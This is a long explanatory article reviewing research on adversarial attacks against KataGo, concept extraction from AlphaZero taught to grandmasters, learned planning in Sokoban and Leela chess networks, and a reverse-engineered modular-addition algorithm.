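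Pelrine's wins directly tested his reading of the games. If he had picked out the wrong features, such as the exact order of moves, his games would have gone differently. The wins don't explain why KataGo fails. To investigate that, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few groups differed strongly at layer 26. The researchers treat this as a lead for further work.

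### Retraining the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. The retrained adversary still used a ring but set it up a little differently.

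In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) describe an adversary that beat KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary used a new attack to beat it in 91% of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give up two stones in an exchange where KataGo needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo's developers added examples of both attacks to its training in February 2024. A further ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

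Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence with nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of games to the last one at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

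KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness arises because its type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, learns to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits. This counts against the suggestion, and they now think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may never have to learn about rings.

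The later ring attacks look to a human player like slight variations on the first, and none is much harder to stop. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against them. KataGo had only examples to learn from, so it learned to handle the rings it had seen but stayed vulnerable to new ones.

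## Extracting AlphaZero's chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

Go professionals could see Leela Zero's top moves and its ratings of them, but they had to work out any general ideas for themselves. In chess, researchers have tried to extract such ideas directly from the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that beat the strongest earlier chess programs. Like the Go programs, it combines a neural network with tree search. It learned chess entirely through self-play, without any human games, so its network might have contained nothing that a chess player would recognise.

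### Looking for concepts that players can name

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, started with concepts people already had. They treated a concept as a formula that turns a position into a number. For the "bishop pair", the formula gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had written scores for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 concepts of their own.

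They ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through AlphaZero's network for each concept, and trained a probe to predict the concept from the activations z at one layer:

minimise L(w·z + b, c) + λ‖w‖₁

Here c is the true value of the concept, L is the prediction error, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a few of the numbers in the activation. The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer, and repeated this for versions of the network from different points in a million steps of training. The results for each concept formed a grid showing when in training, and at which layers, the concept could be read from the activations.

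Two edges of the grid are controls. Layer 0 is the board itself, and step 0 is a network with random weights. A probe's success at either edge would be little evidence of what AlphaZero had learned. Many concepts scored low on both edges and stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, when the scores began to climb quickly. In the trained network, they typically rose through the first 10 of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. One exception was the score for whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, which kept rising through the later layers. This suggests that the network looks ahead a little, a possibility that other researchers have since tested in chess networks.

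A network can represent a concept without using it, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from the human concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function maps the sum to a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). When the only concepts were the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the weights took about 128,000 steps to settle close to the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. With broader concepts, material (the total worth of the pieces) and space began to matter after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had no clear weight until after 8,000 steps and didn't matter much until about 32,000.

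Probes could read Stockfish's imbalance score, which concerns the mix of pieces each side has, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer that the policy and value function share. The score also contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's evaluation, so the network seems to have represented imbalance without relying on it. This evidence is only correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge for concept methods like theirs, and testing reliance properly would require an intervention.

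Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, provided a second source of evidence. Before he saw the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version trained for 16,000 steps lost all 100 games against the one trained for 32,000, and Kramnik thought this was because it had only a crude idea of what the pieces were worth. He found that later improvements had more to do with king safety and judging which attacks would work. The value predictions show much the same order, with material first.

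AlphaZero learned its basic openings soon afterwards, mostly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. At the start of training it gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits (entropy measures how evenly the choices are spread). By the end this had dropped to 2.86 bits, roughly the same as choosing evenly among seven moves. Human players' first moves became more varied over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human records come from fairly expert players while AlphaZero's include the early stages of its training.

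The openings also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, many experts consider Black's two main third moves equally good. Two runs of AlphaZero gave about 90% of their probability to one of these, the Berlin defence, and two other runs gave nearly as much to the other. A researcher who saw only one of these runs could easily have concluded that AlphaZero had discovered which move was better. Any idea taken from a single trained network may likewise be specific to that training run.

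All of these probes could only search for concepts that already had a formula, which is a serious limit for anyone who wants to learn something new from AlphaZero. There were signs that the network contained more. Most of the readable concepts appeared in the first half of the network, so the later layers were either choosing a move or computing things that were not on the list. Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to read in some layers as AlphaZero grew stronger. McGrath and colleagues also used an automatic method to break the activations into recurring parts, and they couldn't explain most of the parts it found in the later layers.

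### From two lines of play to a concept vector

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for these missing concepts in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025. They wanted concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, so they couldn't start with a list of names and started with AlphaZero's choices instead.

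Their concepts are reasons for plans that take several moves. In one of their positions, White has an attack against a weakened king, and most players would continue it by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. According to its calculations, only this plan keeps White's advantage. A probe for a single position could easily miss this idea, because it depends on where the pieces are going.

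Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart in Elo, the standard chess rating system, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. A disagreement suggests that the stronger version had learned something relevant to the position fairly late in training.

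From each position, the tree search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, along with many lines that it considered and rated lower. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations at every step of the preferred line and of an inferior one. They then looked for a vector v, a list of numbers as long as the activation, that gave the preferred line a higher score throughout:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t ≤ T

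The activations after t moves are z⁺ₜ in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ in the inferior one, and T is the length of the line. Minimising the sum of absolute values makes the vector sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Suppose the activations had only three entries, and were (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) in the inferior one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives them scores of 5 and 1, which satisfies the condition with a single nonzero entry. As written, the conditions also allow a vector of all zeros, which has the smallest possible sum, so a working version has to require a minimum gap between the scores.

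The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is only locally best. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers could reverse the inequality. They could also leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The activation at one of the layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 entries, so a huge number of vectors could separate a single pair of lines, many of them for reasons unrelated to chess strategy. They therefore compared the preferred line with several inferior ones, including some that branched off a move or two later. Each added line rules out more vectors, but a vector that passes every comparison may still fit only the position it came from.

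Other researchers have also contrasted good and bad examples to study language models. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects this method with work by Zou and colleagues, who used directions in a model's activations to monitor and control its behaviour. The method has an advantage in chess because AlphaZero's search provides and rates the examples, so nobody has to label them.

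The researchers chose to search for concepts in layers 19 and 23 after comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones. They ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games through the network, did the same with positions from AlphaZero's own games, and measured the rank of each set of activations. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. At layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into policy and value function, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, in the policy part, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games.

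Schut and colleagues take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. It could also mean that AlphaZero reaches stranger positions. To check for this, they measured the rank of the raw boards, which was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728) than for human games (730). This check only partly addresses the concern, because rank reflects how much individual squares vary and is a poor measure of unusual combinations of pieces.

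### Testing the concepts on a weaker network

The search produced a large number of vectors, many of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues sorted them mainly by checking whether a student network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected more positions in which it separated AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. They called these positions prototypes and used them to teach the student and, later, the grandmasters.

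The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. It had to know how to play chess but not know the concept, so the researchers took the latest version that chose the same move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and trained the student to copy the final version, the teacher, by minimising

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

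KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it compares the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each possible move in position x, and the sum runs over the training positions. After training, the researchers counted how often the two networks picked the same best move in the test positions.

For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Both groups had the same teacher and kind of lesson, so they differed mainly in which positions they saw. The students that trained on a concept's prototypes improved considerably more on new positions for that concept. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they did as well on these positions as AlphaZero had after a further 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play.

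Schut and colleagues mostly used the network experiment as a filter, but it is also a case of an explanation improving training. They used a direction in a strong network's activations to select chess positions, then trained a weaker network on those positions and the strong network's preferred moves. The weaker network learned faster, although it was not given the direction itself.

The comparison with self-play slightly overstates the method's benefit. A network trained by self-play has to discover good moves, while the student could copy them from a much stronger teacher. The student's 50 passes also match the longer self-play training only on positions for one concept. The comparison with random positions is more informative because both groups had a teacher.

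However, students that trained on a concept's prototypes also improved more than the other students on random positions. This suggests that prototypes could make a better training set, but it weakens the evidence that each vector captures a distinct idea, because the prototypes may just have been more instructive about chess in general. A sharper test would train a student on one concept and test it on a different one. If the vectors stood for separate ideas, the student should improve much more on the concept it had studied.

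The students in the published learning curves were also very weak, since they were versions of AlphaZero after 16,000 rounds of training. If this count is comparable with McGrath and colleagues', this is the stage at which Kramnik thought the program had barely learned what the pieces were worth. A grandmaster would already know much of what such a student still had to learn. Passing the filter therefore shows that a set of positions can teach a near-beginner with an excellent teacher, but it doesn't show whether an expert would benefit.

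The filter was strict all the same, and removed 97.6% of the candidates.

### Removing concepts that appear in human games

A concept could be useful but already known to every strong player. Schut and colleagues had no objective way to tell from a verbal description whether an idea was new, since almost any idea sounds familiar once it is put into words. For example, "give up a pawn for space" could describe thousands of ordinary moves as well as one that would surprise a world champion. They therefore measured novelty using AlphaZero's activations.

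From each set of games, human and AlphaZero's, they calculated a list of basic directions, starting with those that account for most of the variation in the activations. Then they tried to rebuild each concept vector v by adding together multiples of the first k directions from one list or the other:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

The u's are the basic directions, and β and γ are the weights that make their combinations as close to v as possible. Each term is the remaining error, so the score is positive when AlphaZero's directions approximate v more closely. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

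The surviving vectors fit AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may still know the ideas behind them. Players know many ideas that they rarely get to use, or that they avoid because the ideas are hard to handle under time pressure. The test may also favour AlphaZero, because the concept vectors came from positions in its own games. The novelty score therefore seems most useful for choosing promising candidates. The researchers had to find out from the best players whether the ideas were new to them.

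### Four grandmasters and a queen sacrifice

Grandmaster is the highest title in chess, and the four grandmasters who took part were all also current or former world champions in some form of the game. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues published the players' scores without names.

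Each player worked on three or four concepts. In the first phase, they looked for the best continuation in 12 to 16 positions, four per concept. In the second, they saw the same positions again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved four new puzzles for each of the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned randomly to the first or third phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

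The researchers never gave the players a name or description of a concept, so the players had to work out for themselves what the puzzles had in common. The researchers chose this approach partly because chess players are used to learning from sets of puzzles on one theme, and partly because a written explanation could have been wrong.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
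| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the players' correct answers rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. All four improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle.

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to bring out on move nine. The grandmaster placed it on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre, while AlphaZero placed it on g5. Black can then chase the bishop back to e3 by advancing a pawn to h6. White seems to have gained nothing and given Black a free pawn move.

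That pawn move makes White's queen sacrifice work a few moves later. In AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White gets no quick checkmate and simply goes on developing pieces. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed enough that White stands better, but if the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the way they fitted together surprised the grandmaster.

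A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. On the 21st move, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn right in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this one too, and after seeing the solution called the pawn move "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They acknowledge that this description is rough and that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They also graphed how the concept's vector relates to vectors for familiar ideas, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links are plausible for both puzzles, but they would be plausible for a great many chess positions. It seems nobody has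 yet put the concept into words that a player could use in a new game.

### How much the scores can show

The apparently large gains come from only 11 extra correct answers. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error appears to be too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Whole-number changes that fit this pattern and average 0.85 have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average would still be more than twice a standard error of 0.3, but that comparison treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent. They came from four people, and a player who was more alert in the third phase could have done better on several concepts at once. A cruder check counts only the rises and falls. If each were equally likely,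 eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. By the third phase, the players had practised this kind of puzzle and seen 12 to 16 solutions, many of them strange. They could have learned that the obvious move was usually wrong and that a quiet move on the other side of the board was worth considering. That would raise their scores even if they hadn't learned any particular concept.

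Schut and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain, but argue that players at this level always look for non-obvious moves and so should be harder to prime than ordinary players. That is reasonable for chess in general, but less convincing for puzzles selected because AlphaZero's choice was unusual, since even a world champion wouldn't know that in advance. The player who initially got none of 12 puzzles right had the most to gain from learning it.

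Some student networks trained on random positions, so the researchers could subtract the benefit of having a strong teacher. The grandmasters had no equivalent control, which would have been a second group that studied AlphaZero's lines in equally hard positions from a mixture of concepts and then took the same final test. Without such a group, the results can't separate the benefit of AlphaZero's concepts from the benefit of seeing its moves. Those moves were available long before anyone examined the network's internals, and people had already drawn lessons from them by hand. The new step was to sort positions by an internal direction, and the study doesn't show how much this helped.

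Players may also have learned to recognise similar positions. If the puzzles for one concept share an opening or a pawn structure, a player could reuse a move from one puzzle in the next without understanding the principle. The two published examples are some evidence against this, because they come from different stages of the game and require different moves. Settling the question would require comparing all the puzzles.

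An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. In some positions only one plan keeps the advantage, so matching AlphaZero is the same as playing well, but in others a different move might be nearly as good. No one measured whether the grandmasters did better in their own games afterwards, although researchers had that kind of evidence for Go professionals.

It is unclear whether the vectors are faithful to AlphaZero. Each one separates good lines from bad ones in many positions, so AlphaZero's activations contain the information, but AlphaZero may not have used it to choose the good lines. The preprint by Schut and colleagues includes a test that amplifies concepts inside the network, which is the right kind of test for this, but the journal article relies mainly on the teaching results. A vector that picked out instructive positions would have made good puzzles even if AlphaZero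 didn't use the information it captured.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. The players could only read the lines they were given. Schut and colleagues would like players to try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so that a player who preferred the bishop on e3 could find out what was wrong with it.

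As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication. Schut and colleagues could not share AlphaZero's code or the games behind their work because both are proprietary, and they kept the players' individual answers private, so outsiders can't check the concept vectors or rescore the tests. But they published all the puzzles, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, still competes at the top level of computer chess. Another group could extract new vectors from Leela, or give the existing puzzles to a few dozen strong players and show half of them AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions as a control.

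## Planning found inside Sokoban and chess networks

Schut and colleagues took their concept vectors from lines of play that AlphaZero's search had produced, and it remained unclear whether the network used the vectors. Other researchers have asked whether a network can work out future moves without a search program. They tested this by changing the network's activations and checking what it did next. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One wrong push can make the level unsolvable, even if the player only finds out 30 moves later.

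### An agent with no planning module

Programs that plan usually have a model, which predicts what each action will do, and a search procedure that tries out actions in the model. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a Sokoban agent that has neither. Its network is recurrent, meaning its activations carry over from one time step to the next. Each of its three layers keeps a list of numbers for every square of the grid and updates it mainly from the lists of neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and the researchers call each pass a tick.

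The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. It trained on 900,000 levels with four boxes each, and after a billion steps it solved 99% of new levels of the same kind. An agent with a built-in model for simulating the future solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. To test the last, they held the trained agent still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same picture. This improved the agent's performance by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which they had selected because a weaker agent failed each one ten times. But an agent with a large stock of learned habits might behave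 in much the same way, so it was still unclear how this one chose its moves.

### Reading a route and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes for two concepts that apply to each square of the grid: the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. Each answer k has its own vector w_k, and the probe picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with g, the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square.

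The agent never visits most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right but would find no route. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real moves and adds few false ones. Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that read only the board. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on hard levels and got F1 scores of 86% for box pushes and 72% for the agent's steps. Their box probe could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

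When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. In another, the agent's plan switched a box to a different target. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks, the probes predicted its eventual actions more accurately.

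To find out whether the agent acted on these routes, they built levels with a short way and a long way to the solution. Left alone, the agent took the short way. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short way, and the vector for a suitable direction to a square at the start of the long way:

g ← g + w_k

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level using the longer route. The experiment included 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route, and each test was repeated with random vectors of similar size.

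| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, though results varied enormously between vectors. Perhaps any large disturbance on the shorter route can sometimes send the agent the other way. The "never" vector may also partly represent "blocked", since the agent never enters walls either. In that case, the agent would be responding to a false map rather than a changed plan.

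Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test that mostly avoids this worry. On standard hard levels, they raised the probe's score for a new direction at a single square and set its scores for the other answers to zero. With the box probe, the agent's action changed as intended in 49% of cases. The figure was 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. With the probe for the agent's own steps, it was only 7%, although changing the agent's route had worked best in Bush and colleagues' simple levels. On hard levels, the plan seems to consist mainly of box pushes, and the agent's steps follow from those. But many attempts may have failed because editing one square leaves the old route in place on all the others.

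The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues point to the routes that the agent changed after they ran into an obstacle. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to find a stored value for each plan and couldn't, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and pick the best.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partially reverse-engineered the network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, and their results may explain both findings. They found that particular entries in each square's list store the future moves. The weights connecting these entries encode how each action changes a position, so they extend a route from one square to the next, forward from a box or backward from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, and another route can then grow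 instead. A network built like this could drop a bad route without ever scoring a complete plan, though whether that counts as evaluating the plan depends on how "evaluate" is defined.

### Pacing before the first push

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. This looks like a fault, since the agent loses 0.1 points for every step in their version of the game. They collected 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels and found that most began within the first five steps.

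They argue that training rewarded the agent for pacing because it gives the network time to finish its plan. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so wasting six steps can easily be worthwhile if it prevents a push that ruins the level. The probe results are consistent with this explanation. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same time step in other games, and it then rose faster during the cycle than outside one (0.96 percentage points per step against 0.60).

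This could still mean only that the agent wanders when it has a poor plan. To test this, whenever a cycle was about to begin, the researchers held the agent still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as it had after pacing for at least 30 steps, so the walking itself evidently did little. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent pacing or standing still stayed about the same.

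Giving the network six extra computation steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles and raised the solve rate by 4.7%. The network's weights didn't change. It just made more passes over the same picture before its first move. In the levels it could solve only with the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. The solve rate dropped slightly beyond 16 extra steps.

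Guez and colleagues had found the benefit of extra steps years before anyone probed the network, so that finding didn't come from the explanation. The explanation did lead to another improvement. The original agent could only play on a 10 by 10 grid, because the last part of its network needed an input of exactly that size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with probes that read the next action from every square, plus a few fitted weights to combine the probes' outputs, and left the recurrent layers unchanged. The new version solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, including one of 13 by 17, but the original agent couldn't have attempted any of them.

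### Patching activations in a chess network

Researchers chose the Sokoban agent partly because it is small and easy to study. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built to win games. They studied only Leela's policy network, without its tree search. This network takes a position and assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass through 15 layers. A similar network playing without search has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, well above most amateurs. The network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads carry information between squares.

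They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that had one clearly best line of play and that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting each side's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its activations for h4 should matter to that choice. The researchers tested this with activation patching, which works as follows:

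1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability p of the correct first move.
2. Make a corrupted copy of the position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. The change must make Leela reject the correct move but hardly affect the small network, so that it matters for reasons that are hard to see.
3. Run Leela on the corrupted copy and save its activations.
4. Run Leela on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations of a single square with the saved ones.
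5. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.
6. Repeat for every square and layer.

A large fall means that the replaced activations contained information the network needed. In the early layers, the square with the altered piece mattered most because nothing else differed between the two positions. In the last layers, the first move's landing square mattered most. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square became unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding these three squares, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

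Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting this one connection to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's 4,095 other connections together had much less effect. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. The researchers also took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from passing on information about that move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test.

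Finally, they trained a probe to find where the third move would land. It compares the activations h of each square y with those of the first move's landing square t₁:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

Here U and V are tables of learned weights and c is a constant. After layer 12, the highest-scoring square was correct in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe alone couldn't have produced the 92% result.

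### Whether look-ahead in puzzles is planning

All this evidence comes from positions where look-ahead was especially likely. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles, and the connection in the twelfth layer no longer stood out there. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and they did not test whether it compares different lines.

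The result on h4 also has a simpler possible explanation. The network could learn that a rook able to reach a certain square near a trapped king is dangerous, and store that fact on the square. Patching the square would then hurt the network's performance even if it never worked through the moves in order. The choice of corruptions makes a very simple rule of this kind unlikely, since the small network should have learned it too, but a more complex rule could still produce the result.

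*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. Probes could find the landing square of the fifth move, and that of the seventh with low but better than random accuracy. The head in the twelfth layer seemed to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves in a similar way, which suggests that the network can reuse one mechanism at different depths. However, the head mattered most when a sacrifice led to checkmate, and in some other kinds of puzzle no single head mattered much.

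Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Damaging the activations for the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, which is some evidence that the network compares alternatives. But Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may not be sharp, because a mechanism that links patterns over seven moves does part of what a search does.

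A network may also look ahead correctly and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025, revised 2026) found the move Leela would choose at each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. By similar criteria, Leela solved 23,601. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one. Patching and probing gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller on the forgotten ones, so the look-ahead still seemed to be working.

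Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves too strongly. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, again without retraining. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The shift also solved about a third of the puzzles no layer had got right before, so it must do more than recover answers the network had already found. Part of the gain may come from a general push towards aggressive moves, which work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games.

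The last layer still improves the network's play overall. In a tournament between the layers, moves read from the layer before it earned a rating of 1,670, and the full network earned 2,268. The last layer's preference for safety makes the network miss some correct sacrifices, but it probably helps in most other positions. When Sandmann and colleagues restored Leela's tree search, the program found the solutions lost in the last layer, though it needed more search than it would have with the policy from one layer earlier.

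## An addition algorithm nobody taught, and its reuse in other models

Researchers have explained parts of the Sokoban and chess networks, but most of what those networks compute is still unknown. Networks that only do arithmetic are easier to analyze. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This is modular addition, which people do with 12 when they work out that four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The training data contained only pairs of numbers and the right answers. The researchers reverse-engineered the network and found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles.

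### Adding by rotation

The network was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It first looked up an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, for each input. An attention layer then combined the information about the two inputs, a layer of 512 neurons processed the result, and the last step scored each of the 113 possible answers.

The method is easier to follow with the prime 7. On a dial with the numbers 0 to 6 spaced evenly around it, each step is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4°. To add 5 and 4, the dial is turned five steps (257.1°) and then four more (205.7°). The total is 462.9°, or one full turn plus 102.9°, which is the position of the 2. This is also the remainder after dividing 9 by 7, but the dial gives it without division because a full turn returns to the start.

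The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2πk/p. Here p is the prime, and the frequency k is a whole number that sets how far the dial turns for each unit. To add two angles, the network has to multiply these values together:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 5 and 4 with k = 1, the first line gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The network then scores every possible answer c by turning the dial back c steps:

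score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

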